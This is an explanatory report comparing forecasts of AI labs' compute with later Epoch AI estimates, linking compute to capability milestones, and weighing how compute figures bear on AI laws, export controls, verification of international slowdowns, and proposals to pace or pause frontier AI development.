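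Some of the growth in the labs' shares comes from companies reassigning chips they already own. Dean assumed that Google and Meta each used around 30% of their AI chips to develop general AI at the end of 2024, and that Google would use 90% and Meta 80% by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's later estimates for the end of 2025, 46% for Google DeepMind and 52% for Meta's lab, are between Dean's figures for 2024 and 2027.

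### How the forecast has held up

Dean and Epoch AI use the same unit, so their figures are easy to compare. The later estimates for the labs come from Epoch AI, with 90% intervals in brackets. Dean gives no figure for OpenAI at the end of 2025, so the table uses the forecast's 9% share for the leading lab around that time.

| | Dean, April 2025 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2024 | 8.5 million | about 6.7 million |
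| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million | about 20 million |
| OpenAI, end of 2024 | 460,000 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.6 million | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) |
| Anthropic, end of 2024 | 360,000 | 209,000 (145,000–298,000) |

The forecasts for the end of 2025 look excellent because two errors partly cancelled out. Dean's starting figures were too high, and the growth he predicted was too slow. In 2025 the world stock roughly tripled, while he had forecast that it would double, and OpenAI's compute grew 4.5-fold instead of the predicted 3.4-fold.

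Dean forecast that OpenAI's share of world supply would rise from 5.4% to 9%, very close to the 5.7% and 8.7% that later estimates imply. The error was in the growth of world supply, even though that supply is easier to measure than a lab's computing power.

Anthropic's figure was 70% too high. Dean thought much of its compute came from a cluster of 400,000 Trainium2 chips that Amazon had recently added. Those chips would equal about 264,000 H100e, more than Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic's whole fleet. If Epoch AI is right, a good part of the cluster wasn't running yet.

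World supply has stayed ahead of Dean's forecast. Dean expected 40 million H100e at the end of 2026, but at recent growth rates makers had sold that many by the end of September. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will be around 135 million at the end of 2027, compared with Dean's forecast of 100 million. Some of the excess will come from the choice of number format. Dean expected a Rubin chip to equal six H100s, but by NVIDIA's specifications it equals 8.8 in 8-bit arithmetic and only four in 16-bit.

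### What the leading lab does with its compute

Dean also projected how the leading lab would divide its compute, and called this part a best guess:

| Use | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% |
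| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 2% | 4% |

Experiments jump in 2027 because, in the scenario, once AI does the research, ideas are plentiful and the chips to test them are scarce. Only 6% of the lab's compute runs the AI researchers, but by late 2027 that is about a million H100e, which Dean calculates is enough for 600,000 copies.

Dean's broad division for 2024 agrees fairly well with what OpenAI showed its investors. Epoch AI reads those documents as showing that 44% of compute spending went to training, 29% to research and 26% to inference. Dean's figures are 40% for training, 25% for data, experiments and AI researchers combined, and 33% for customers.

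The forecast for 2025 was worse, because OpenAI spent about half of its compute budget on customers rather than the 30% Dean assumed. Subtracting Dean's 32% for customers and monitoring from the forecast fleet of 1.6 million H100e leaves 1.1 million for R&D, compared with a later estimate of about 870,000. Dean's fleet figure was slightly too low, but the R&D figure, which matters more to the scenario, was about a quarter too high. Anthropic has stayed closer to Dean's split, with paying and free users together accounting for at most a third of its compute spending in the first half of 2026.

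### How much room the labs have left

By the end of 2027, Dean's shares for the five leading American labs add up to 65% of the world's compute. A share can't pass 100%, so growth of this kind has to stop at some point. Epoch AI made the same argument in May 2026 with simpler numbers. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the running stock, their compute grows fourfold a year and the world's grows threefold. After t years:

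their share = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

The share doubles when (4/3)^t equals 2, so t = ln 2 ÷ ln(4/3) = 2.4 years.

| Years from now | World stock | Two labs' compute | Two labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 27% |
| 2 | 9 | 16 | 36% |
| 3 | 27 | 64 | 47% |
| 5 | 243 | 1,024 | 84% |

The 20% is a fair starting point, because the two labs' estimated 2.9 million H100e at the end of 2025 was 18% of a running stock of 16 million, or 24% if only 12 million were running.

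A forecaster who applied the world growth rate to the two labs would predict a ninefold increase in two years. The true increase was sixteenfold, so the forecast would be 44% too low. The same forecaster would predict the date of a sixteenfold increase only six months late, because it takes two and a half years at threefold annual growth.

The result depends more on the gap between the two growth rates than on either rate. If the labs' computing power grows fourfold a year and the world's grows 2.5-fold, the labs' share doubles in a year and a half and reaches 100% in under three and a half years. If the labs' growth slows to 3.5-fold and the world's computing power keeps tripling, the share takes four and a half years to double. OpenAI's plans suggest some slowing. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its power capacity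 will grow 2.5-fold a year from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, compared with about threefold a year in the previous two years.

The same numbers give the labs' share of each year's new chips, which is higher than their share of the stock:

share of new compute = share of stock × (lab growth − 1) ÷ (world growth − 1)

If OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the running stock of AI compute, and their compute quadruples while the stock triples, they take 30% of the new compute. Outside forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts for each lab at the end of 2026 imply roughly this share, because Epoch AI translates them into another year of fourfold growth. If Anthropic instead ends the year with 3.5 gigawatts, as people familiar with its plans expected, and OpenAI's compute still quadruples, the two labs add 7 to 8 million H100e. That is a little under a quarter of the 32 million added if the running stock triples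 from 16 million.

### After the share stops rising

If the two labs start with a 20% share, increasing that share can multiply their compute by five at most. The practical limit is lower because companies that run advertising systems, cloud services and open-weight models will keep some chips. World production has no such limit, and in Epoch AI's example it contributes a factor of nine in the first two years. World supply therefore matters more in longer-range forecasts. A forecast of OpenAI's compute next year depends mostly on its share, while a forecast of the leading labs' combined compute in 2031 depends almost entirely on how many chips the world can make and pay for.

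Once the labs' share of the world's AI computing power stops rising, either their growth slows to match that of the world supply or the world supply has to grow faster. For the labs to keep growing fourfold a year, chipmakers would have to sell four times as much computing power each year. Chips become about 30% more cost-effective per year, so spending would have to grow by 4 ÷ 1.3, or about threefold, each year. If capital spending on AI reaches $1 trillion in 2027, as Epoch AI supposes, it would have to reach about $3 trillion in 2028 and more than $9 trillion in 2029, which is 8 to 9% of the world's present economic output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI were already making the economy grow dramatically faster.

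If spending stopped growing, compute would still increase for years. Suppose a lab's stock of chips has just tripled in a year, so two thirds of its compute is less than a year old. If spending then stays flat and chips provide 30% more compute per dollar each year, the stock grows by 87% in the first year, 60% in the second and 49% in the third. This is much slower than the 200% growth of the year before, but labs could still train bigger models.

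### From compute to dates

Forecasting AI progress from compute requires a rule that connects the two. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) builds one around the time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The longest time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

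Their model starts from the assumption that the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the lab's algorithms:

time horizon = F(algorithmic efficiency × training compute)

Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute, and good ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Under these assumptions, algorithmic efficiency soon settles into growing in proportion to experimental compute. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of R&D compute, the model reduces to one line:

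growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of R&D compute

Growth rates are measured on a logarithmic scale, so half of fourfold growth is twofold growth. If a lab's R&D compute doubled each year instead of quadrupling, its time horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

The compute in this model is one lab's, rather than the world's, and excludes what the lab uses to serve customers. Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's R&D compute from 2018 to 2025, using its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, and set c from the past growth of that compute. For the future, they took OpenAI's own spending forecasts to 2030, as reported by The Information, and assumed that the computing a dollar buys would keep growing at its historical rate. Projected compute stays close to the past trend until about 2028, then grows more slowly.

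AI reaches a time horizon of one month in 2029 on the old trend and in 2033 with the slowdown. If the AI has to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%, the milestone comes seven years later than on the old trend.

Harder milestones suffer longer delays because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If growth falls to a fraction f of its old rate on some date, then:

delay = (1 ÷ f − 1) × years between the slowdown and the milestone's old date

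If growth is cut in half, a milestone that was due one year after the slowdown comes one year late, and one that was due four years after it comes four years late.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the rule by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in a family use nearly the same algorithms, so differences between them should mostly reflect compute. The time horizon rose fairly steadily, by a factor of about 2.8 for each tenfold increase in training compute, though the gains tapered off somewhat for the largest models. When the researchers included that tapering in the forecast, the delay in reaching a one-week time horizon grew from two years to seven. Two families are too few to show which version is right, and the five-year difference is as large as many of the delays being forecast.

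The model also assumes that compute, not researchers, limits the search for better algorithms. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without more chips. With human researchers added to the model, halving compute growth would still cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, instead of 50%. AI researchers could change the result much more. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that coding agents had probably more than doubled the output of individual researchers at Anthropic by mid-2026. The same page lists work from July 2026 in which Whitfill and Tom Cunningham model the feedback that the earlier forecast left out.

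### Progress that compute didn't predict

The forecast relied on the time horizon growing at a constant rate, but its growth has sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that time horizons began growing 40% faster in October 2024, and that the best score on Epoch's capabilities index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), three of four measures show strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. By November 2026, METR estimated that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

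A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's R&D compute and its time horizon had grown at nearly the same rate. If that relationship held, R&D compute would also have to grow about tenfold a year. OpenAI's R&D compute only tripled in 2025, and Anthropic's spending on R&D compute rose about fivefold in the year to mid-2026. Compute therefore grew too slowly to explain the growth in capability.

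At the faster pace, a one-month time horizon would arrive in about 2027, before the slowdown in compute growth that was expected to delay it. That slowdown could still delay later milestones, but the published dates are outdated.

Pretraining loss also gives a measure of progress separate from compute. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* disclosed the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on internal company code the models hadn't seen. A lower loss means the model predicts the text better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that began solving open problems in mathematics about 0.76.

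Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of 13 of these models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold during 2024 and 2025, but at the slower rate its loss fell by only 0.044 in those two years. At the faster rate, the same fall takes less than four months, in which OpenAI's computing power would grow only about 1.5-fold even if it were quadrupling every year.

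OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) plausibly suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its fleet and its stock of ideas grew, then solved the problem and used both at once. If so, compute did lead to better models, but up to two years late. A forecaster with perfect figures for OpenAI's fleet would have expected too much from pretraining in 2024 and 2025 and too little in 2026.

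The break could also be partly an artefact. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. The way OpenAI splits text into pieces also affects the score, but OpenAI changed it with GPT-4o in 2024, so that change can't easily explain a break in 2026.

Loss is an incomplete measure of progress in any case, because it ignores reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and set out this objection. The Chinese news site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for OpenAI's models, with scores from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index:

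| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

For these models, the way OpenAI used its compute mattered more than the amount. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's final training run cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4o's. GPT-4.5's capability score was 10 points higher than GPT-4o's, while o1's was 15.5 points higher, even though the extra training behind o1 probably took far less compute than GPT-4.5's run.

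In 2026, loss may instead have improved faster than capability. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers noted on 5 December that capability indices don't show the break visible in OpenAI's loss. They suggest that models differ in how much they gain from writing out a longer answer, which loss doesn't measure. This is only a hypothesis, but it is a good reason not to treat the sevenfold figure as a sevenfold acceleration in AI progress.

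Anthropic is the clearest evidence that a lab with a large fleet of chips doesn't necessarily do large training runs. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), though a reply there points out that Anthropic's largest models may have taken more. Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. At 40% of peak speed, the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025 could do 10²⁶ FLOP in about 30 hours.

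McCandlish credits much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and expects AI to speed up the search for them even if training runs don't grow much. Labs still need chips to test those algorithms, so his figures are less of a problem for forecasts based on R&D compute than for forecasts based on the size of the largest training run. But a forecast based on R&D compute would need a new estimate of how much progress each unit of that compute brings, and that number has changed a great deal since Whitfill and colleagues measured it in 2025.

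## Which figure each decision needs

Some rules about compute apply to the training of a single model, and others to a country's chip supply or to how a lab divides up its chips. The table shows which quantity matters for each of five kinds of decision, and whether outsiders can estimate it well enough.

| Decision | Quantity it depends on | Can outsiders estimate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which models a safety law covers | operations used to train one model | yes, except near the threshold |
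| How strictly to control chip exports | what the other country's largest labs could use | roughly |
| Whether countries are keeping to an agreed limit | all chips, including undeclared ones | no |
| How much research a lab may do | the lab's compute in use, by purpose | no |
| How to end a cap on training runs | what each lab could use when the cap ends | only very roughly |

### Laws with a training threshold

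The EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, though the developer can argue otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also assess the model's risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and they normally have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident. They must also send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes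 SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act as largely about disclosure by the biggest companies.

None of these thresholds measures a lab's fleet. A developer with 1,000 H100e running at 40% of peak would pass the European threshold after about five months and the Californian one after four years.

A lab can also have a very large number of chips and still release models below SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than that to train, so they probably weren't "frontier models" under the law. Anthropic's company-wide duties would still apply if its largest models passed the threshold. The EU's rules probably cover more of the Claude models, because the EU threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP and also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data.

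Outside estimates are good enough for most models. Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o, 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, starts at the European threshold and stays well below the Californian one. A range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would span the Californian threshold, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the model exceeded it, but the developer knows the true number and has to apply the law to it.

Better algorithms pose the harder problem because they keep reducing the compute needed for a dangerous model. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has proposed reviewing compute thresholds at least once a year and eventually replacing them with capability tests.

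The United States briefly required reports on clusters of chips as well as on models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, covered any AI training cluster in a single data centre that could do 10²⁰ operations a second, which takes about 50,000 H100e. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Export controls

Export controls restrict a whole country's supply, but an official usually wants to know how much they slow the country's best labs. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, so the same budget buys about 38% less of it.

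Converting this into time requires a link between compute and progress. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese labs, including what the Chinese labs rent abroad. It thinks this should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* Sixteenfold is four doublings, so if every doubling is worth the same amount of time:

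lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(ratio of compute)

By this rule, the 60% price increase delays a Chinese lab by about two months. Chinese companies also spent only about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies did in 2025, which would delay them by another 6.5 months. The controls may have caused part of that spending gap too, by leaving Chinese companies with fewer good chips to buy.

National supply would understate the US lead over China. About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 went to the United States and 10% to China. That ratio of seven implies a lead of nine months, while the ratio between labs implies 13 months.

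Chip controls also can't remove everything Chinese labs gain from American ones. The Institute for Progress thinks Chinese labs win back about half of the 13 months through distillation, which means training on the outputs of American models. ChinaTalk suspects they gain somewhat more, because they can also copy methods that American labs have already tested and buy the same training data later for less.

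How China divides its chips matters as well. Chinese companies owned a little over a million H100e at the end of 2025. A lab with a third of those would have had slightly less than OpenAI did a year earlier. If the government had put all of them into one project, that project would have had nearly as much compute as Anthropic. Controls that look effective while a dozen companies share the chips could therefore look much weaker if Beijing decided to pool them.

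Anthropic wants the US government to tighten the controls and close loopholes. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks majorities of both parties in the Congress elected in November 2026 probably support stronger controls and more action against smuggling.

### Counting every chip

An international limit on AI development is the one case in which world supply is clearly the right figure. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose halting dangerous advances in AI until development can continue safely. To check compliance with such an agreement, inspectors need to know about chips that nobody has declared:

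undeclared chips = chips made − chips declared − chips scrapped

A small percentage error in the estimate of world supply can hide a large project. Grok 4 was trained on 100,000 H100e, which is 0.25% of the roughly 40 million sold by the end of September 2026. The chip makers that Epoch AI leaves out of its estimate could account for nearly 10% of the world's AI compute. A gap of that size is tolerable in a forecast, but an inspector who relied on the estimate could miss a project with as much compute as a leading lab.

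Inspectors checking compliance with an international AI slowdown would need the chip makers' own records. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that the leading makers hand over details of everything they have produced and sold. Inspectors would compare these with the compute that known projects declare, then look for hidden data centres in satellite images and electricity use. The article argues that this is feasible because so few companies make advanced chips.

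Even a complete count wouldn't show what the chips are being used for. An AI Frontiers article therefore proposes letting American and Chinese inspectors into each other's labs, with access to work logs, code and records of chip use. Sceptics reply that countries won't accept inspections that expose trade secrets, and that the technology for checking chips without exposing them isn't ready. The article responds that spies and departing staff already leak so much that inspectors would reveal little more. That argument may persuade a government that fears its rival's AI more than it values its own labs' secrets, but it is unlikely to persuade the labs.

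### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "pacing" AI development, or deliberately slowing it. In August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four ways of doing this within the United States:

- a temporary ban on improving frontier models
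- minimum shares of each company's compute for outside customers and for safety research
- a ban on using AI models less than about nine months old to help with AI research
- a limit on the risk each company may create, as judged by outside assessors.

The minimum shares depend most directly on compute figures. The suggested minimums are 70% for running models for outside customers and 25% for safety research that the company publishes, which leaves 5%. For a lab with 1.19 million H100e, as Anthropic had at the end of 2025, that means:

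| Use | Share | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Outside customers, at least | 70% | 833,000 |
| Published safety research, at least | 25% | 298,000 |
| Everything else, including capability research | 5% | 60,000 |

The 60,000 H100e are about 8% of the 790,000 H100e that Anthropic was probably using for research, training and internal work, including some safety work.

Sixty thousand H100e is still a lot for a single training run. At 40% of peak, they could do 10²⁶ FLOP in about 25 days. The rule would mostly limit how many experiments a lab could run alongside its training.

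The amount of compute in the 5% also grows with the fleet. If a lab's compute quadrupled every year, its 60,000 H100e would grow to 790,000 in a little under two years. A rule with fixed percentages therefore causes a large initial delay, after which the lab's research compute grows as fast as its fleet.

The AI Futures Project modelled a version in which the rule takes effect when companies reach "Automated Coder", the point at which they would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They assume that all of the 5% goes to capability research and that the published safety research advances capabilities as much as another 5% would. Under these assumptions, the lab in the example would have the equivalent of 119,000 H100e for capability research.

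In the model, most of the extra time comes while AI is still relatively weak. The group would prefer it later, when moving too fast is more dangerous and AI can do more of the safety research itself. The nine-month rule is closer to this, with less delay at first and more later. The group's favourite option is the limit on risk, if assessors can make it work, because a company would then slow down only when doing so improved safety. In the group's example, each of three companies could create roughly a 1% risk of an irreversible AI takeover per month.

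### Loopholes

The AI Futures Project points out several ways around the minimums. A lab could sell computing to an outside company that uses the lab's models to generate training data, then buy the data back, and the computing would count as customer use. A lab could also train on records of its customers' conversations. The group proposes that labs agree to do neither. Under a complete pause, with every chip serving customers, labs could still generate training data and save it for later, and their engineers could keep finding cheaper ways to run models.

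Safety research is harder to define. Much of it also makes models more capable, and a regulator knows less about the work than the lab does. The proposed solution is to make labs publish the results and most of the code, so that a lab that used these chips for capability research would fund the work alone and share the benefits with its rivals. But labs might then keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful. The group suggests starting with a minimum of 5% and raising it to 25% only if the work improves safety without improving capabilities too much. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, likes the idea of a safety minimum but expects that defining what counts will be hard.

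The unit would matter too. Suppose a lab has 70 H100s and 30 Rubins, and gives all the H100s to customers. Customers then have 70% of the chips but only 21% of the computing power, because each Rubin is worth 8.8 H100s.

The definition of a company would also matter. Five percent of DeepMind's estimated compute at the end of 2025 is about 79,000 H100e, but 5% of all the compute Google had running is 171,000. If Google could also count its cloud customers towards the 70%, DeepMind might have to give up much less than a lab like Anthropic.

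Outsiders couldn't enforce any of this from public estimates, because the 90% interval for Anthropic's fleet is nearly 15 times as wide as the 60,000 H100e at issue. The proposal therefore relies on auditors inside each company with roughly an employee's access. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to something similar in September, as *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) describes. The company had begun working with outside evaluators by November.

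One reader on the AI Futures Project blog objected that a company can withdraw voluntary access just when an audit starts to constrain it, whereas bank examiners have a legal right to enter. Another argued that no existing federal law covers how companies allocate compute, and that passing one and writing the rules would take four to six years. A third replied that Congress can pass emergency laws within days. Both timelines are possible, but a process of four to six years would end after most of the group's dates for Automated Coder.

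### A pause on larger training runs

Suppose governments had capped training runs at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of Grok 4's, from the end of 2025 to the end of 2028. Whether AI would advance suddenly when the cap ended depends partly on how much compute labs could use that day.

A lab like Anthropic could have 7 to 40 million H100e by then, if the cap didn't slow its growth. Half of that fleet, running for 100 days at 40% of peak, could do a training run 50 to 270 times the cap. The same calculation with all the chips that makers might have sold by then gives a run 2,300 times the cap, but no lab could do that run.

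Labs could do such a run immediately only if the cap ended suddenly or they found a way around it. In *Cruxes for overhang*, on the AI Impacts blog, Stein-Perlman writes that a cap might end suddenly if it expires, a court strikes it down, or a government panics about a foreign rival. He suggests raising the limit gradually, or replacing it with safety audits of large training runs. If the limit rose fivefold every six months, labs would have to wait for three or four increases before they could legally do a run 50 to 270 times the size of the old cap.

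The jump also depends on how far progress catches up. If labs returned at once to where they would have been without the cap, three years of fivefold yearly growth would put the largest training run at 125 times the cap. If progress only resumed at its old speed, AI would stay three years behind. Stein-Perlman expects something in between.

A cap on the size of training runs may also do less than its supporters hope. This cap would hardly have affected most of the Claude models released in 2026. Labs would keep improving their algorithms during the pause, which would leave AI with less catching up to do at the end but also give labs better algorithms for the first large run.

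### The case that a pause makes things worse

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* makes a detailed case for a dangerous rebound. It criticises Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause improvements in AI software from about 2030 but keep building chips. Total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, so:

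speed-up = 5^(log₁₀ of the growth in compute)

If the agreement collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks, 25 times as fast. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would take less than a day, roughly 600 times as fast. Cheating would also become more tempting, because one secret project could win before anyone noticed.

These figures use total compute, but the speed of a secret project depends on the chips it controls. In Plan A, the American share of world compute falls from 80% to 35% by 2040, and China's rises from 8% to 20%. If each country put all its compute into one project, the same formula would give a speed-up of about 350 times for the American project and 1,200 times for the Chinese one.

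Plan A tries to prevent cheating by putting each country's data centres where the other could destroy them. Forethought doubts that a country would destroy the other's data centres, since it would expect to lose its own in return. It prefers halting chip production and letting software improve slowly. Governments could allow more chips later if that proved safer, but would find it very hard to destroy chips that companies already had. One drawback of this approach is that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does.

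Forethought admits that a faster explosion adds little risk if disaster was almost certain anyway. The extra chips matter much more if the original risk was only about 10%, because they could allow an explosion that wouldn't otherwise happen. The AI Futures Project accepts that unused compute is a danger in a long international agreement but thinks it matters less for a pause within the United States, which might last only a year or so. If a lab's compute quadrupled in that year, the formula would give a speed-up of about 2.6 times. A pause also gives researchers extra time before the rebound, which could be worth more than the time they lose during it.

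### Objections from the labs

Experts told Fortune (2026) that no lab can credibly slow down alone, because it might lose ground to less cautious rivals. The labs want rules that apply to everyone at once, with some way to verify compliance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he supports slower development and proposes legal speed limits on AI that improves itself.

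An agreement among the labs could break competition law. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, warns that courts could treat one as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing exemptions offer only partial protection, so labs would probably need the government's involvement or a new law. President Trump opposes binding AI rules and might veto such a law. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could get the 60 votes it needs in the Senate, but overriding a veto would take 67.

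The Institute for Progress's figures allow a rough test of the China objection. Cutting a lab's research compute 13-fold is 3.7 halvings, which would set the lab back about 12 months. That delay would use up nearly all the lead American labs should have from their chips. ChinaTalk still thinks the United States would probably stay ahead, because Chinese labs would have fewer new American models to learn from. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up even if American development stopped completely. On these estimates, a one-year slowdown would be risky but would probably leave the United States ahead, while a three-year slowdown would need China's agreement.

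### What disclosure would add

Governments could learn much more without limiting research. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend more openness about AI research, though they aren't sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh the harms. They point out that OpenAI described GPT-3's design, training methods and data in detail in 2020. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies share how they divide their compute, publicly or with outside assessors.

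Neither EU law nor SB 53 requires a lab to report its total compute or how it divides that compute between research and customers. The EU can ask a developer how much compute it used to train a model, and SB 53 covers safety plans, incidents and risks. The best recent information on Anthropic's split came from its IPO prospectus, because American securities law requires companies to tell investors about their costs.

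Disclosing even one more number could help. If Google disclosed that DeepMind's share of its running chips was 46%, Epoch AI's interval for the lab would narrow from 1.01–2.55 million H100e to about 1.2–2.1 million. OpenAI could remove a one-in-ten doubt about its fleet by saying whether its 1.9 gigawatts includes cooling. Neither disclosure would reveal how the labs train their models, though competitors would learn something about the labs' capacity from both.
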